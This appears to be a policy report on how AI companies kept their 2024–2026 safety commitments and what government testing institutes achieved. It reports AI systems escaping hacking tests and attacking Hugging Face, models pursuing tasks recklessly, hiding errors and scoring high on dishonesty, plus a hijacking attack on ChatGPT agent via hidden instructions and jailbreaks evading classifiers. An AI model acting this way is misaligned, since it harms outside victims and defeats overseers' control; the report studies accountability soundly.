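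In August Anthropic reported that AI had made its internal research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low but considered it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. METR's evaluators had seen a private version of the report and other confidential data, and Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the review.

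Five days later, Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the statement from Anthropic's amended prospectus, the document a company files before selling shares to the public. Anthropic based the decision on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models. In a system card dated the day before, it had written that its newest model probably had not met the threshold.

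Williams and Freund note that Anthropic had previously used the threshold in version 3.0 to define its highest level of research automation. As Karnofsky understood the old policy, reaching that level would have required Anthropic either to protect the weights against state-backed thieves or to pause. Anthropic dropped the pause commitment less than nine months before the situation it was made for arrived, when its leaders already thought that situation might be close.

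The old policy would not necessarily have produced a pause. Anthropic could have used its competitor clause, or it might never have declared the threshold crossed if that had meant pausing. The November declaration is decent evidence for Karnofsky's claim that milder consequences make honest assessments easier. Securities law may also explain the declaration, because a company selling shares can be liable for misleading investors about something this important.

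### The delay of November 2026

On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. Anthropic wanted time to improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment. Amodei writes that no incident prompted the delay, and he calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (passage reproduced in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

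The policy did not require the training delay. Under version 3.4, which was still current in early December, Anthropic must delay development in two situations. In one, it has or will soon have a model past the research threshold, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow. The November filing arguably satisfied the first half of that test, but Amodei's description of the race rules out the second half. In the other situation, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, but nobody appears to believe that they have. Otherwise, the policy leaves Anthropic free to pause whenever it thinks best, as it made explicit in April.

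The policy comes closer to requiring the pause on general releases. Anthropic has promised to keep its filters for chemical and biological weapons at least as strong as the first ones, whatever its rivals do, so it might have to hold back a model that it could not filter that well. The policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, so it did not require the restrictions that Anthropic placed on Mythos in April 2026 because of the model's skill at finding software vulnerabilities.

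These decisions are real sacrifices, and they count against the view that a company will never slow down while its rivals press ahead. But they are weak evidence that the *policy* has force. Amodei presented the steps as a demonstration of principles he wants Congress to write into law, so the hope of shaping legislation may have mattered more than any existing commitment. A company can also reverse decisions it made voluntarily. After Anthropic had temporarily changed its pace on an earlier occasion, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing", not "ad hoc decisions to slow down".

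The delay may also have had little effect on the danger. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a group that models how AI might develop, estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5 to 7% of the six weeks. A small effect is plausible because Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues and its competitors have not stopped. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, called the essay a step in the right direction but argued that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an international agreement. The six weeks could still hurt Anthropic's competitive position, since most of its advantage over its rivals is a lead of a few months.

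## Company histories: OpenAI, Google, xAI and others

Anthropic has described how its own policy works in practice in more detail than any other company. Most of the evidence about the other companies comes from journalists, watchdog groups and former employees. Their accounts are good evidence of how voluntary promises fail, but because they mainly cover lapses, they are a poor basis for estimating how often this happens.

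### Google's late model card

In Seoul in May 2024, Google promised to "publicly report" its models' abilities and its assessments of their risks, and to disclose whether outside bodies such as government institutes had taken part in testing. In late March 2025 it opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public and advertised it as far ahead of its rivals. It did not publish a model card, Google's name for a system card, and Fortune (2025) reported the omission on 9 April.

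Google published a six-page model card on 16 April. *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, a timeline by the campaign group PauseAI, says the card did not mention outside testing. Twelve days later Google added a reference to "third party external testers" but did not name them. It published a longer report in late June.

That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter that called the delay "a troubling breach of trust". Google replied that it was keeping its public commitments and that its testers included Britain's AI Security Institute (Nolan 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). Google did not say in its reply when the institute had tested the model. It had not given the institute access before the March release.

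Much of the dispute was about what counts as a release. Google called the March version experimental and the April version a preview, and in May it said a detailed technical report would come with the final version. Yet the public could use the model throughout. The parliamentarians asked Google to define deployment as when the public gains access, to publish its reports on a fixed timetable, and to name its outside testers and the dates of their tests.

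Google had made this promise to governments, and nobody alleged that the model had crossed a threshold in Google DeepMind's own framework. Press coverage may have hastened the first model card, which appeared a week after Fortune's report, but Google may already have planned to publish it then.

In February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 for hard problems. Deep Think scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, against 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google DeepMind's framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes how the Midas Project questioned Google about the update. Google first replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations covered it, and later added that it had run further safety tests. A week later it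 released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running on the new model. Google may still have followed its framework, because the framework calls for evaluations and Google says it ran some, but it did not publish them at the time.

### xAI's missing documents and its honesty limit

xAI also signed the Seoul pledge. Its February 2025 draft framework consisted largely of placeholders, and the company gave itself until 10 May to finish it. The Midas Project noticed when that date passed, according to Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*. The finished framework came out on 20 August.

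In July 2025, xAI released Grok 4 without a system card. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, asked the company whether a card existed and got no answer. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, said the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities but gave no results. Samuel Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, called the lack of reporting "reckless". Marks worked for a competitor, but anyone could check that xAI had not published a card.

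xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (August 2025) was more specific than many others. It required a model to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and it set the 50% limit on dishonesty in the MASK test. But it was no stricter about publishing test results. It stated only that xAI "may publish" them, so xAI could withhold the results for another model like Grok 4 without violating that provision.

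About a week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a model for programmers, which had a dishonesty rate of 71.9%. According to Gallagher, xAI said the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. The sentence that sets the limit contains no such exception. Gallagher adds that dishonesty is arguably more dangerous in a model that acts on its own, as coding models often do. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, had a rate of 49%. This may have been a coincidence, or xAI may have worked to get below its limit, which would be some evidence that the limit had practical force.

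This is the clearest breach in any of these histories, and outsiders could identify it because xAI had committed to a numerical limit. xAI kept the limit in its next framework, the *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), and declared that the document complied with California's SB 53. From January 2026, xAI therefore risked a penalty if it exceeded the limit again. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) omits the number. xAI may have lost confidence in the test, but removing the number also made another breach much harder to prove.

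### OpenAI's "High" and "Critical" models

OpenAI followed its framework most clearly in biology. In July 2025 it decided to treat ChatGPT agent, a model that can carry out tasks on the web, as "High" in biological and chemical risk. It said this was a precaution, as it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. The framework required safeguards at that level, and OpenAI introduced them. One automated monitor picked out conversations about biology, a second judged whether the content was dangerous, and OpenAI could ban users. The burden on OpenAI was moderate, since it still released the model.

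GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model that OpenAI rated "High" in cybersecurity, led to the Midas Project's complaint under SB 53. Gallagher points out that in the introduction to its safety report, OpenAI said it was "activating associated safeguards", but on page 29 it conceded that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard. Steven Adler and Zvi Mowshowitz both rejected OpenAI's defence that the wording was ambiguous. No outside body could settle the question before the release, so OpenAI went by its own reading.

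In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its forthcoming model Astra had reached the next level up, "Critical", for cyber abilities. This means roughly that the model might find and exploit unknown software flaws without human help. OpenAI paused some of its work on the model, Constantin reported on 7 August in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (2026). It also delayed Astra's wider release while it tightened security, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns* (2026).

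Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and reward, and put its largest training run on hold. OpenAI also introduced monitoring that checks every piece of text a model produces and aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed, and OpenAI now requires it for reinforcement learning on its most capable models.

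This is the best evidence that OpenAI's framework has practical force, because the company named its own threshold as a reason for accepting substantial sacrifices. But OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives a second reason, the Hugging Face breach a month earlier, which might have led a prudent company to slow down even without a framework. OpenAI's response also fell short of the framework's wording, which commits the company to "halt further development" at a critical threshold. OpenAI paused only part of the work and never firmly concluded that Astra had reached the threshold.

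The interruption was also short. OpenAI had released Astra models by mid-September, when the Midas Project alleged that the company had not published the risk assessments it promised for them, according to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI is now rewriting the framework, but even without a rewrite it could weaken its safeguards under the competitor clause.

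### The testing incidents of 2026

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face announced that it had suffered an unusually automated cyberattack. According to Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, the company had reported it to the police without knowing who was responsible. Five days later OpenAI disclosed that its own models had carried out the attack after escaping from a test of their hacking skills. Booth says the immediate damage was limited, but that a similar attack on a hospital or power grid could have been much worse.

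Other companies then disclosed similar incidents. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic described four cases in which its Claude models entered real outside systems during tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. It found that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted signs that their surroundings were real, but it found no attempt to hide what they had done. Google and Meta also disclosed escapes, according to *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese article based on reporting by The New York Times.

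All four companies had published frameworks, but they barely covered these tests. Anthropic's policy has had no threshold for cyberattacks since February 2026. Meta's main clause for high-risk models restricts external release, and a model under test has not reached that stage. OpenAI had promised to run its models in isolated environments and did so, but the isolation failed.

The problem comes partly from how if-then commitments are designed. A company tests a model to find out whether it needs stricter safeguards, so the test itself may take place without them. OpenAI was not running its monitoring on the model that escaped because, as its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki explained, the company had underestimated what the model could do. A framework could avoid this by requiring strong containment and monitoring for every new model until tests show that it is safe to relax them. That would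 be expensive because companies would have to apply these measures even to models that turned out to be harmless.

None of the four companies faced consequences under the frameworks, but OpenAI did change its conduct. It brought in METR to investigate and on 26 August published METR's findings alongside its own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). In September it disclosed six more incidents under a new scheme for reporting misaligned behaviour, including cases in which models had hidden errors, according to The Irish Times' *‘You do not answer to corporations or governments’* (2026). OpenAI had no legal duty to disclose much of this, but it could hardly have stayed silent about the first attack when a victim was already talking to the police.

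### Warnings inside OpenAI

On 29 September 2026 The New York Times reported that two OpenAI employees had warned top executives months before the attack (reproduced in Business Standard, *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security*, 2026). In emails that the newspaper's reporters saw, the employees worried that OpenAI was not adequately monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees said the company added no security measures in response.

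The emails are good evidence that the warnings reached the right people and that the schedule was one reason they did not act. The claim that nothing changed has weaker support, because it comes from anonymous employees. According to 杨, an OpenAI spokesman replied that the company takes safety concerns seriously, has channels for reporting them, and needs to improve faster.

Defenders of frameworks say a written policy helps employees who want to slow things down. In this case the employees' objection was right, and executives set it aside. OpenAI's framework may have given the employees little to appeal to, since its main safeguards take effect after a model crosses a threshold. At Anthropic, staff who wanted stronger filters could point to a public rule that named the safeguard.

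David Robinson, who left OpenAI after three and a half years, blames the company's culture more than its rules. He oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), and helped draft the Preparedness Framework, according to the Chinese newspaper 新京报's *离职员工爆料OpenAI风险意识不足* (2026). In an essay for *The Atlantic*, he wrote that OpenAI hurried from one launch to the next without enough care, and that AI laboratories should copy the layered precautions of aviation and nuclear power. He is one dissatisfied former employee, but he saw the framework applied to a dozen releases.

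Days later OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said publicly that they had broken its rules on sensitive information and that their views on safety were not a factor (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). Korbak wrote that the reason he was given was how he had communicated with METR, which he said was part of his job. Balesni believed that OpenAI had fired them for putting safety above its short-term interests. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) links the dismissals to the Hugging Face investigation.

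Both accounts could be partly true, since someone can break a confidentiality rule while trying to improve safety. The researchers feared that the dismissals, whatever the reason for them, would discourage others from speaking freely. That would especially weaken voluntary rules, because employees are often the only people who can see a breach.

### Safeguards that spread

These histories leave out much ordinary compliance. METR records that the number of companies publishing frameworks grew from one to twelve. Several companies also adopted similar filters against biological and chemical weapons. Even xAI, which has a poor record on documents, described filters that block help with five steps towards such weapons, from planning an attack to carrying out laboratory work. It identified these steps with outside specialists, including NIST and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. In October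 2026, after outside reviewers reported gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal AI agents, the company described wider monitoring that covers every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of its most capable models.

It is hard to tell how much of this the frameworks caused. Karnofsky's testimony suggests that Anthropic's policy was a major reason the company built its filters. At other companies the cause might be fear of lawsuits, pressure from customers, or the example of rivals.

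The Chinese company Moonshot did not sign the Seoul pledge and is not among the twelve companies with frameworks, but it removed material about cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026, to reduce misuse. This cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The previous model had scored 33%, so the new one was still far better at hacking.

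A company can evidently take such a step without a published framework. Moonshot also had a practical reason to take it, because it planned to publish the model's weights. Anyone who downloads a model can remove the filters around it, but restoring knowledge the model never learned takes more work. This makes it harder to credit frameworks with every safeguard at the companies that have them. A pledge could still help. Moonshot has not promised to keep the material out of its next model, and if it had, outsiders could object if it broke that promise.

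### Cost and detection

The table compares the main cases by what compliance would have required and who first noticed a problem. The entries on compliance are rough judgements, except where OpenAI gave figures.

| Case | Cost of complying | What happened | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro's model card | Low, unless Google had to delay the launch | Published three weeks late, with little on outside testing | Journalists and campaigners |
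| xAI's deadline for its framework | Low | Missed by over three months | The Midas Project |
| Grok 4's system card | Low, unless xAI had to delay the launch | Missing at release | Journalists and a rival's researcher |
| Honesty limit for Grok Code Fast 1 | Moderate: retrain the model or hold it back | Exceeded | The Midas Project |
| Biology safeguards for ChatGPT agent | Moderate: build and run the monitors | Introduced | OpenAI |
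| Extra safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex | Moderate or high | Disputed | The Midas Project |
| Monitoring of OpenAI's hacking tests | About 20% more computing power, at the later standard | No monitoring of the model that escaped | Two employees, months before the attack |
| Critical threshold for Astra | High: two weeks of training paused and the largest run on hold | Partly followed | OpenAI |

The simple economic model predicted that companies would keep easy promises and avoid burdensome ones. These cases fit it only partly. Google and xAI failed to produce documents on time, which is among the easiest promises to keep, while OpenAI slowed its most important AI model, Astra. The economic model can explain both if it also includes the consequences of breaking a promise. A late model card brought some bad publicity and a letter from politicians. OpenAI's models had attacked another company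 a month earlier, and the company would have faced a far worse reaction if Astra had done the same. On that reading, the earlier attack did more than the framework to slow Astra.

The companies also rarely admitted to breaking a promise. Google relied on the word "preview", and xAI exempted a model made for coding. OpenAI read an extra condition into its safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex, and it published no safety report for GPT-4.1, saying the model was "not a frontier model". Some of these readings may be right, but each company decided for itself what its promise meant, and each reading let it release the model on its own schedule. Companies can apparently avoid an inconvenient promise by interpreting it narrowly instead of rewriting it.

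Outsiders mostly caught lapses that were visible from outside, such as a missing document, a missed date or a score above a published limit. They could not see that OpenAI was running dangerous tests without monitoring. Two employees noticed but failed to persuade the company to change course, and the public learned of the problem only after the attack. Outside scrutiny therefore works better on paperwork than on what happens inside the laboratory, where a lapse can do more harm.

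These cases don't show how often companies keep their promises, because journalists are more likely to report a broken promise than a kept one. A company that tests a model properly and releases it on time with a full report gets little press coverage. Suppose, with invented figures, that companies make 100 promises and break ten. If journalists report six of the broken promises and two of the kept ones, three-quarters of the stories will be about broken promises, even though companies broke only a tenth of the promises they made.

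The table can also miss breaches because journalists write most about famous companies, and a company that publishes precise limits or reports its own incidents gives them more to write about. OpenAI has disclosed more incidents than its rivals, according to 杨. Its models may behave worse, or it may look harder for incidents and disclose more of what it finds. A company with a vague framework and no public reports could do worse than any company in the table without being listed there.

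Checking every company that made the same promise avoids some of these problems. In February 2025 The Midas Project (2025) assessed all sixteen companies that had signed the pledge at Seoul and found that most had not met every part of it. The group looks for broken promises, and a company that missed one part may have met others. But because the assessment covered every company that signed at Seoul, the selection did not depend on which ones had already made the news.

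## What the government institutes have been able to do

Government testers can examine a model before its release, sometimes with its safeguards switched off, and can report problems while the company still has time to act. Journalists and campaigners see little of a company's work until it publishes something. In Britain and the United States, government testers need the company's consent to examine a model before release.

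### Three bodies compared

The best-known institutes are the UK AI Security Institute and the American centre called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until late 2026. The EU's AI Office does some of the same work but is part of a regulator.

| | UK AI Security Institute | US centre (formerly CAISI) | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | A government decision | A Commerce Department decision; part of NIST | The European Commission's powers under the AI Act |
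| Resources | About £66 million a year and over 100 technical staff in 2025 | Up to $10 million from Congress in 2024, and a much smaller staff | Over 125 staff in 2025, covering all its AI work |
| Access to models | By agreement with each company | By agreement with each company | The Commission can demand it and fine a company that refuses |
| Publication | Chooses what to publish, within the limits of its agreements | The same | Must protect trade secrets |
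| Power over releases | None | None | No approval needed before release, but the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |

*White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that Bloomberg calls the British institute the world's best-funded government-backed AI body. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the institute has recruited well despite paying less than the companies, and that other national institutes use its free testing software, Inspect. A minister told the House of Commons that it was one of the only labs in the world to have engaged with all the frontier companies (Westminster Brief), though "engaged" could mean anything from a meeting to several weeks of testing.

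When they publish results, both institutes have to consider whether companies will still give them access for the next test. In May 2024 the British institute published results for five leading models without naming them, so readers could learn what such models could do but not which company had the weakest safeguards. The American centre named DeepSeek in a critical evaluation in 2025, but it had not needed DeepSeek's permission because anyone could download the models. The institutes can therefore be most outspoken about companies that release their weights, while the companies with the most capable models keep theirs private.

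The EU's AI Office can evaluate a model without the company's consent. The Commission can do this when a company's documents have not settled whether it complies, or to investigate a systemic risk. It can use the same interface as customers or ask for the source code, and it can appoint independent experts to do the work. A company must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model meets the conditions for the strictest duties, but it does not need permission to release the model. These powers are only four months old, so the office has little record to compare with those of the other two.

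Cavanaugh and Camilleri count similar organisations in ten other countries. Japan's institute, founded in 2024, mainly produces guidance on how to test AI systems. South Korea's institute has had a legal basis since January 2026, when the country's AI Basic Act took effect, but this does not by itself give it power over AI releases. The institute does research, and the science ministry enforces the act.

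### One test from agreement to release

In 2024, the two institutes tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The test is old, but they published an unusually full account of it.

In August 2024 the American institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to major new models before and after release. It had already agreed to carry out joint tests with its British counterpart. Anthropic then gave both institutes access to a new model, and they tested its knowledge of biology, its hacking skills, its ability to write software and do AI research, and how well its safeguards held up. They used question sets, tasks that the model had to carry out with software tools, and experts who probed it by hand.

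The model was somewhat better than its predecessors. In the British tests, it completed 36% of the apprentice-level hacking tasks, compared with 29% for the best model it was tested against. Both institutes found that publicly available jailbreaks could routinely get round its safeguards, as was true of other companies' models at the time.

The institutes gave Anthropic their findings before it released the model on 22 October. They published their report four weeks later and called the results preliminary.

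The agreements set no pass mark, so the jailbreaks did not count as a failure. Anthropic's policy did not require strong protection against jailbreaks for a model at that level either. The company and two governments learned more about the model, but there is no public evidence that the test changed the release.

### Faults that companies fixed

Later tests had clearer effects. In September 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each described problems that the two institutes had found and they had fixed.

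The most specific example is CAISI's testing of OpenAI's ChatGPT agent. CAISI had early access to learn how the system worked, then attacked the released version and found two security flaws. The flaws looked harmless on their own, but CAISI combined them with hidden instructions that hijack an agent. An attacker could then take control of the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on any website where the user had logged in. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them.

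The British institute began working on OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025. OpenAI gave it unpublished details of the safeguards and versions of its models with some protections removed. The institute sent back more than a dozen reports of weaknesses, and OpenAI retrained some filters and changed parts of the product in response. At Anthropic, government testers found a way to disguise a harmful conversation so that the company's classifiers missed it. Anthropic redesigned part of the system because it thought patching that one trick would not be enough.

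These accounts come from the companies, which benefit from looking cooperative, but they are still believable because the two institutes had seen the work and could have objected. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that the British institute has found dozens of vulnerabilities in pre-deployment tests. That total comes from a government annual report and does not show how serious the vulnerabilities were or how many the companies fixed.

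In all these cases the company had good reason to take the advice. A flaw that lets criminals take over customers' accounts is bad for business, and fixing it took a day. Advice to hold back a finished model for three months would be a much harder test of the institutes' influence, and neither institute is known to have given such advice. If one gave it privately and the company ignored it, the public might never find out.

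### The order of 2 June

The American government set up a second route for testing in 2026 and made its security agencies responsible for most of it. President Trump had planned to sign an executive order on 21 May, but he cancelled the ceremony because he feared the text would harm America's lead over China. He signed a shorter version on 2 June without a ceremony.

Under the signed order, a developer can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before release. The earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* describes the 90-day review as mandatory, but Tech Policy Press compared the two texts and reports that both described the arrangement as voluntary and ruled out a mandatory licence. That comparison is the better evidence,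 so the main change was probably to the length of the review, not to whether companies could refuse it.

Section 3 of the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gives the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency 60 days to create a classified set of tests for cyber abilities. The results determine whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The three agencies must consult several bodies, including the Commerce Department, acting through NIST. CAISI already had testing arrangements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to The Next Web, but the order did not put it in charge.

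The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) calls the order "voluntary in form" but notes how much machinery it creates. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed it. In *Trump killed his own AI order*, O'Brien (2026) reports that Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, also thought it a step forward but worried about how much discretion it gave the director of the NSA. He feared that the government could "weaponize" that discretion against companies it was fighting with, such as Anthropic.

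Officials finished the review procedure by August but did not publish it. AI companies had edited the text, and some of their edits may have corrected technical mistakes, while others may have made the review easier to pass. Outsiders cannot tell, because there is no public draft to compare with the final version. This makes the procedure harder to check than a company's own framework, which is public. NIST, by contrast, published the comments it received on its risk guidelines.

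### Eighteen days of export controls

Ten days after Trump signed the voluntary order, his administration forced Anthropic to cut off access to its two newest models.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 June | The Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer. |
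| 26 June | The department let a list of trusted companies and agencies use Mythos 5, along with their foreign employees. |
| 30 June | The department lifted the controls on both models. |
| 1 July | Anthropic began restoring access. |

The dispute began when a researcher at Amazon found a jailbreak in Fable 5 that might help people carry out cyberattacks. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told officials about it, according to Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026). Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and exposed only minor, already known flaws, that other public models could do the same things, and that applying this standard to everyone would halt almost all new releases (*Anthropic Suspends Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026)). A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the problem, according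 to FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

The government did not publish its order or the evidence behind it, so outsiders cannot tell who was right about the danger. The order did get results. The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models* reports that the department lifted the controls after Anthropic added safeguards. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that officials had spent two weeks making sure Fable had "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026).

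Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely legal basis for the directive. The act lets the Commerce Department privately notify a company that it needs a licence for an activity that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The department has often used these notices to stop sales of chip technology to particular Chinese buyers, but it had never used one so broadly, against every foreigner in the world. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told Congress in July that there had been no interagency review and that none was required (S&P Global, 2026).

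It is uncertain whether the order would have survived in court. Export controls normally apply when goods or technical information pass to a foreigner, but Anthropic's customers send questions to a model that stays on the company's servers. Reddie argues that officials treated access to an ability as a transfer of technology, which existing law may not support. The department withdrew the controls after 18 days, and no court appears to have ruled on the question.

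The episode shows that a government without a licensing law can still take a model off the market, at least if the developer is within its reach. But the power is crude. There was no published standard that Anthropic could have met in advance. The order formally applied only to foreigners, but Anthropic shut the models down for everyone to be sure of complying, so American customers lost access too. The episode is also not an example of an institute stopping a release, since the warning came from another company and the models were already on sale.

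The order may also have made later requests harder to refuse. In July, CNBC reported that the administration had asked OpenAI to restrict the release of GPT-5.6 and was now deciding which companies could use the newest models. A White House official denied that it approved releases (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026)). *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) describes this as a shift of power from the companies to the government. That description and the official's denial could both be accurate, because a company that has just seen a rival lose its best product for 18 days would take a request seriously even without a formal refusal.

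### Britain's access to new models

The British institute has had trouble getting early access to companies' models. In April 2024, five months after the Bletchley summit, Politico reported that most leading companies had not yet let it test their models before release. A year later, Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public before giving the institute access.

In September 2026, Anthropic did not give the institute its Mythos 5.1 model, which it described as "only available to a set of U.S. organizations". Politico reported on 24 September that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had tested them. An official said the request was made "because they're American companies" and that the policy covered every new frontier model. The companies had launched Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September (Kelly,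 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*).

The administration dropped the request in October, according to a Telegraph report described in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri say the interruption lasted 17 days. The reversal allowed companies to share models with Britain again but did not require them to.

This happened even though Anthropic had worked with the institute for years and was publicly calling for governments to slow AI development. An institute that tests by consent therefore needs the goodwill of both the developer and its home government. Seventeen days is also a long time at the current pace of releases, and testing a model after its launch cannot prevent harm it does before the tests.

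### Whether Britain has legislated

As of late November 2026, no British law gave the institute power over AI companies, but a bill that might change this was close to passing.

The Labour government elected in 2024 planned an AI bill that would have made the institute an "arm's length government body", more independent of ministers, according to eWeek. The government did not pass an AI bill. In September 2026 it declined to support a backbencher's bill to ban superintelligence, but said it was exploring narrower measures on national security (Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). It announced AI security measures on 12 October, the day after the Telegraph reported that Britain's access had returned (Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026)).

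Around the same time, ministers added a clause on AI to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already in its last stages. Smith (2026) explains in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that if an energy company or a data centre relied on a model, the developer could count as one of its critical suppliers under the clause, wherever the developer was based. The government could then inspect the developer, test the model or require the developer to test it, and impose sanctions if the developer refused.

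The Commons considered the Lords' amendments to the bill on 24 November, and four days later Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) still described it as passing through Parliament. Even if the clause becomes law, it will give powers to the government, which would still have to decide the institute's role in using them.

Smith objects that Parliament had almost no time to examine the clause and that Britain depends on foreign models. She cites GovAI research that found that, compared with the United States, companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the EU. These figures suggest that companies sometimes keep models out of stricter markets. But Britain had no frontier AI law, so other laws or ordinary business reasons must explain many of the delays there, and perhaps in the EU too.

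The MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee want Britain to go further. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), their report published on 18 November, lists ten gaps in British law, including the lack of any statutory power to obtain models, to check companies' safety claims independently, or to restrict or halt a release. The MPs praise the institute but stress that it is not a regulator. They write that nothing in the present arrangement guarantees "action when public and company safety assessments differ".

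The committee also concedes that most of the leading developers are American or Chinese and outside Britain's jurisdiction. Britain could fine a company that does business there or keep its model out of the British market. If Britain had ordered Anthropic to ignore the White House in September, the company would have had to choose between two governments, and it would probably have obeyed the American one because that government could shut it down.

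### Consent and compulsion

One argument for giving institutes legal powers is that a company can now refuse a test, allow too little time for it, or release the model whatever the result. An institute that needs the company's cooperation to test its next model also has a reason to soften its findings. There is no good evidence that either institute has done this, but agreements that keep most findings private would make it hard to detect.

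One argument against letting the institutes block products is that companies might tell a regulator less. OpenAI gave the British institute unpublished details of its filters, as well as models with some protections removed, although no law required this. If the institute could have blocked the product based on what it found, OpenAI's lawyers might have insisted on sharing only the minimum. The safety framework that OpenAI wrote for regulators is already vaguer than its voluntary one.

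This drawback may be smaller than it looks, because a regulator with legal powers can demand information that a company does not volunteer. But the regulator has to know what to ask for. The attack on ChatGPT agent worked because CAISI's staff understood the system well enough to combine two flaws that looked harmless separately, and they might not have found it from a list of required documents. A government could have one body that tests with companies' consent and another that can compel them. It would then have to decide what the first must report to the second, and that decision would affect how open companies are with the first.

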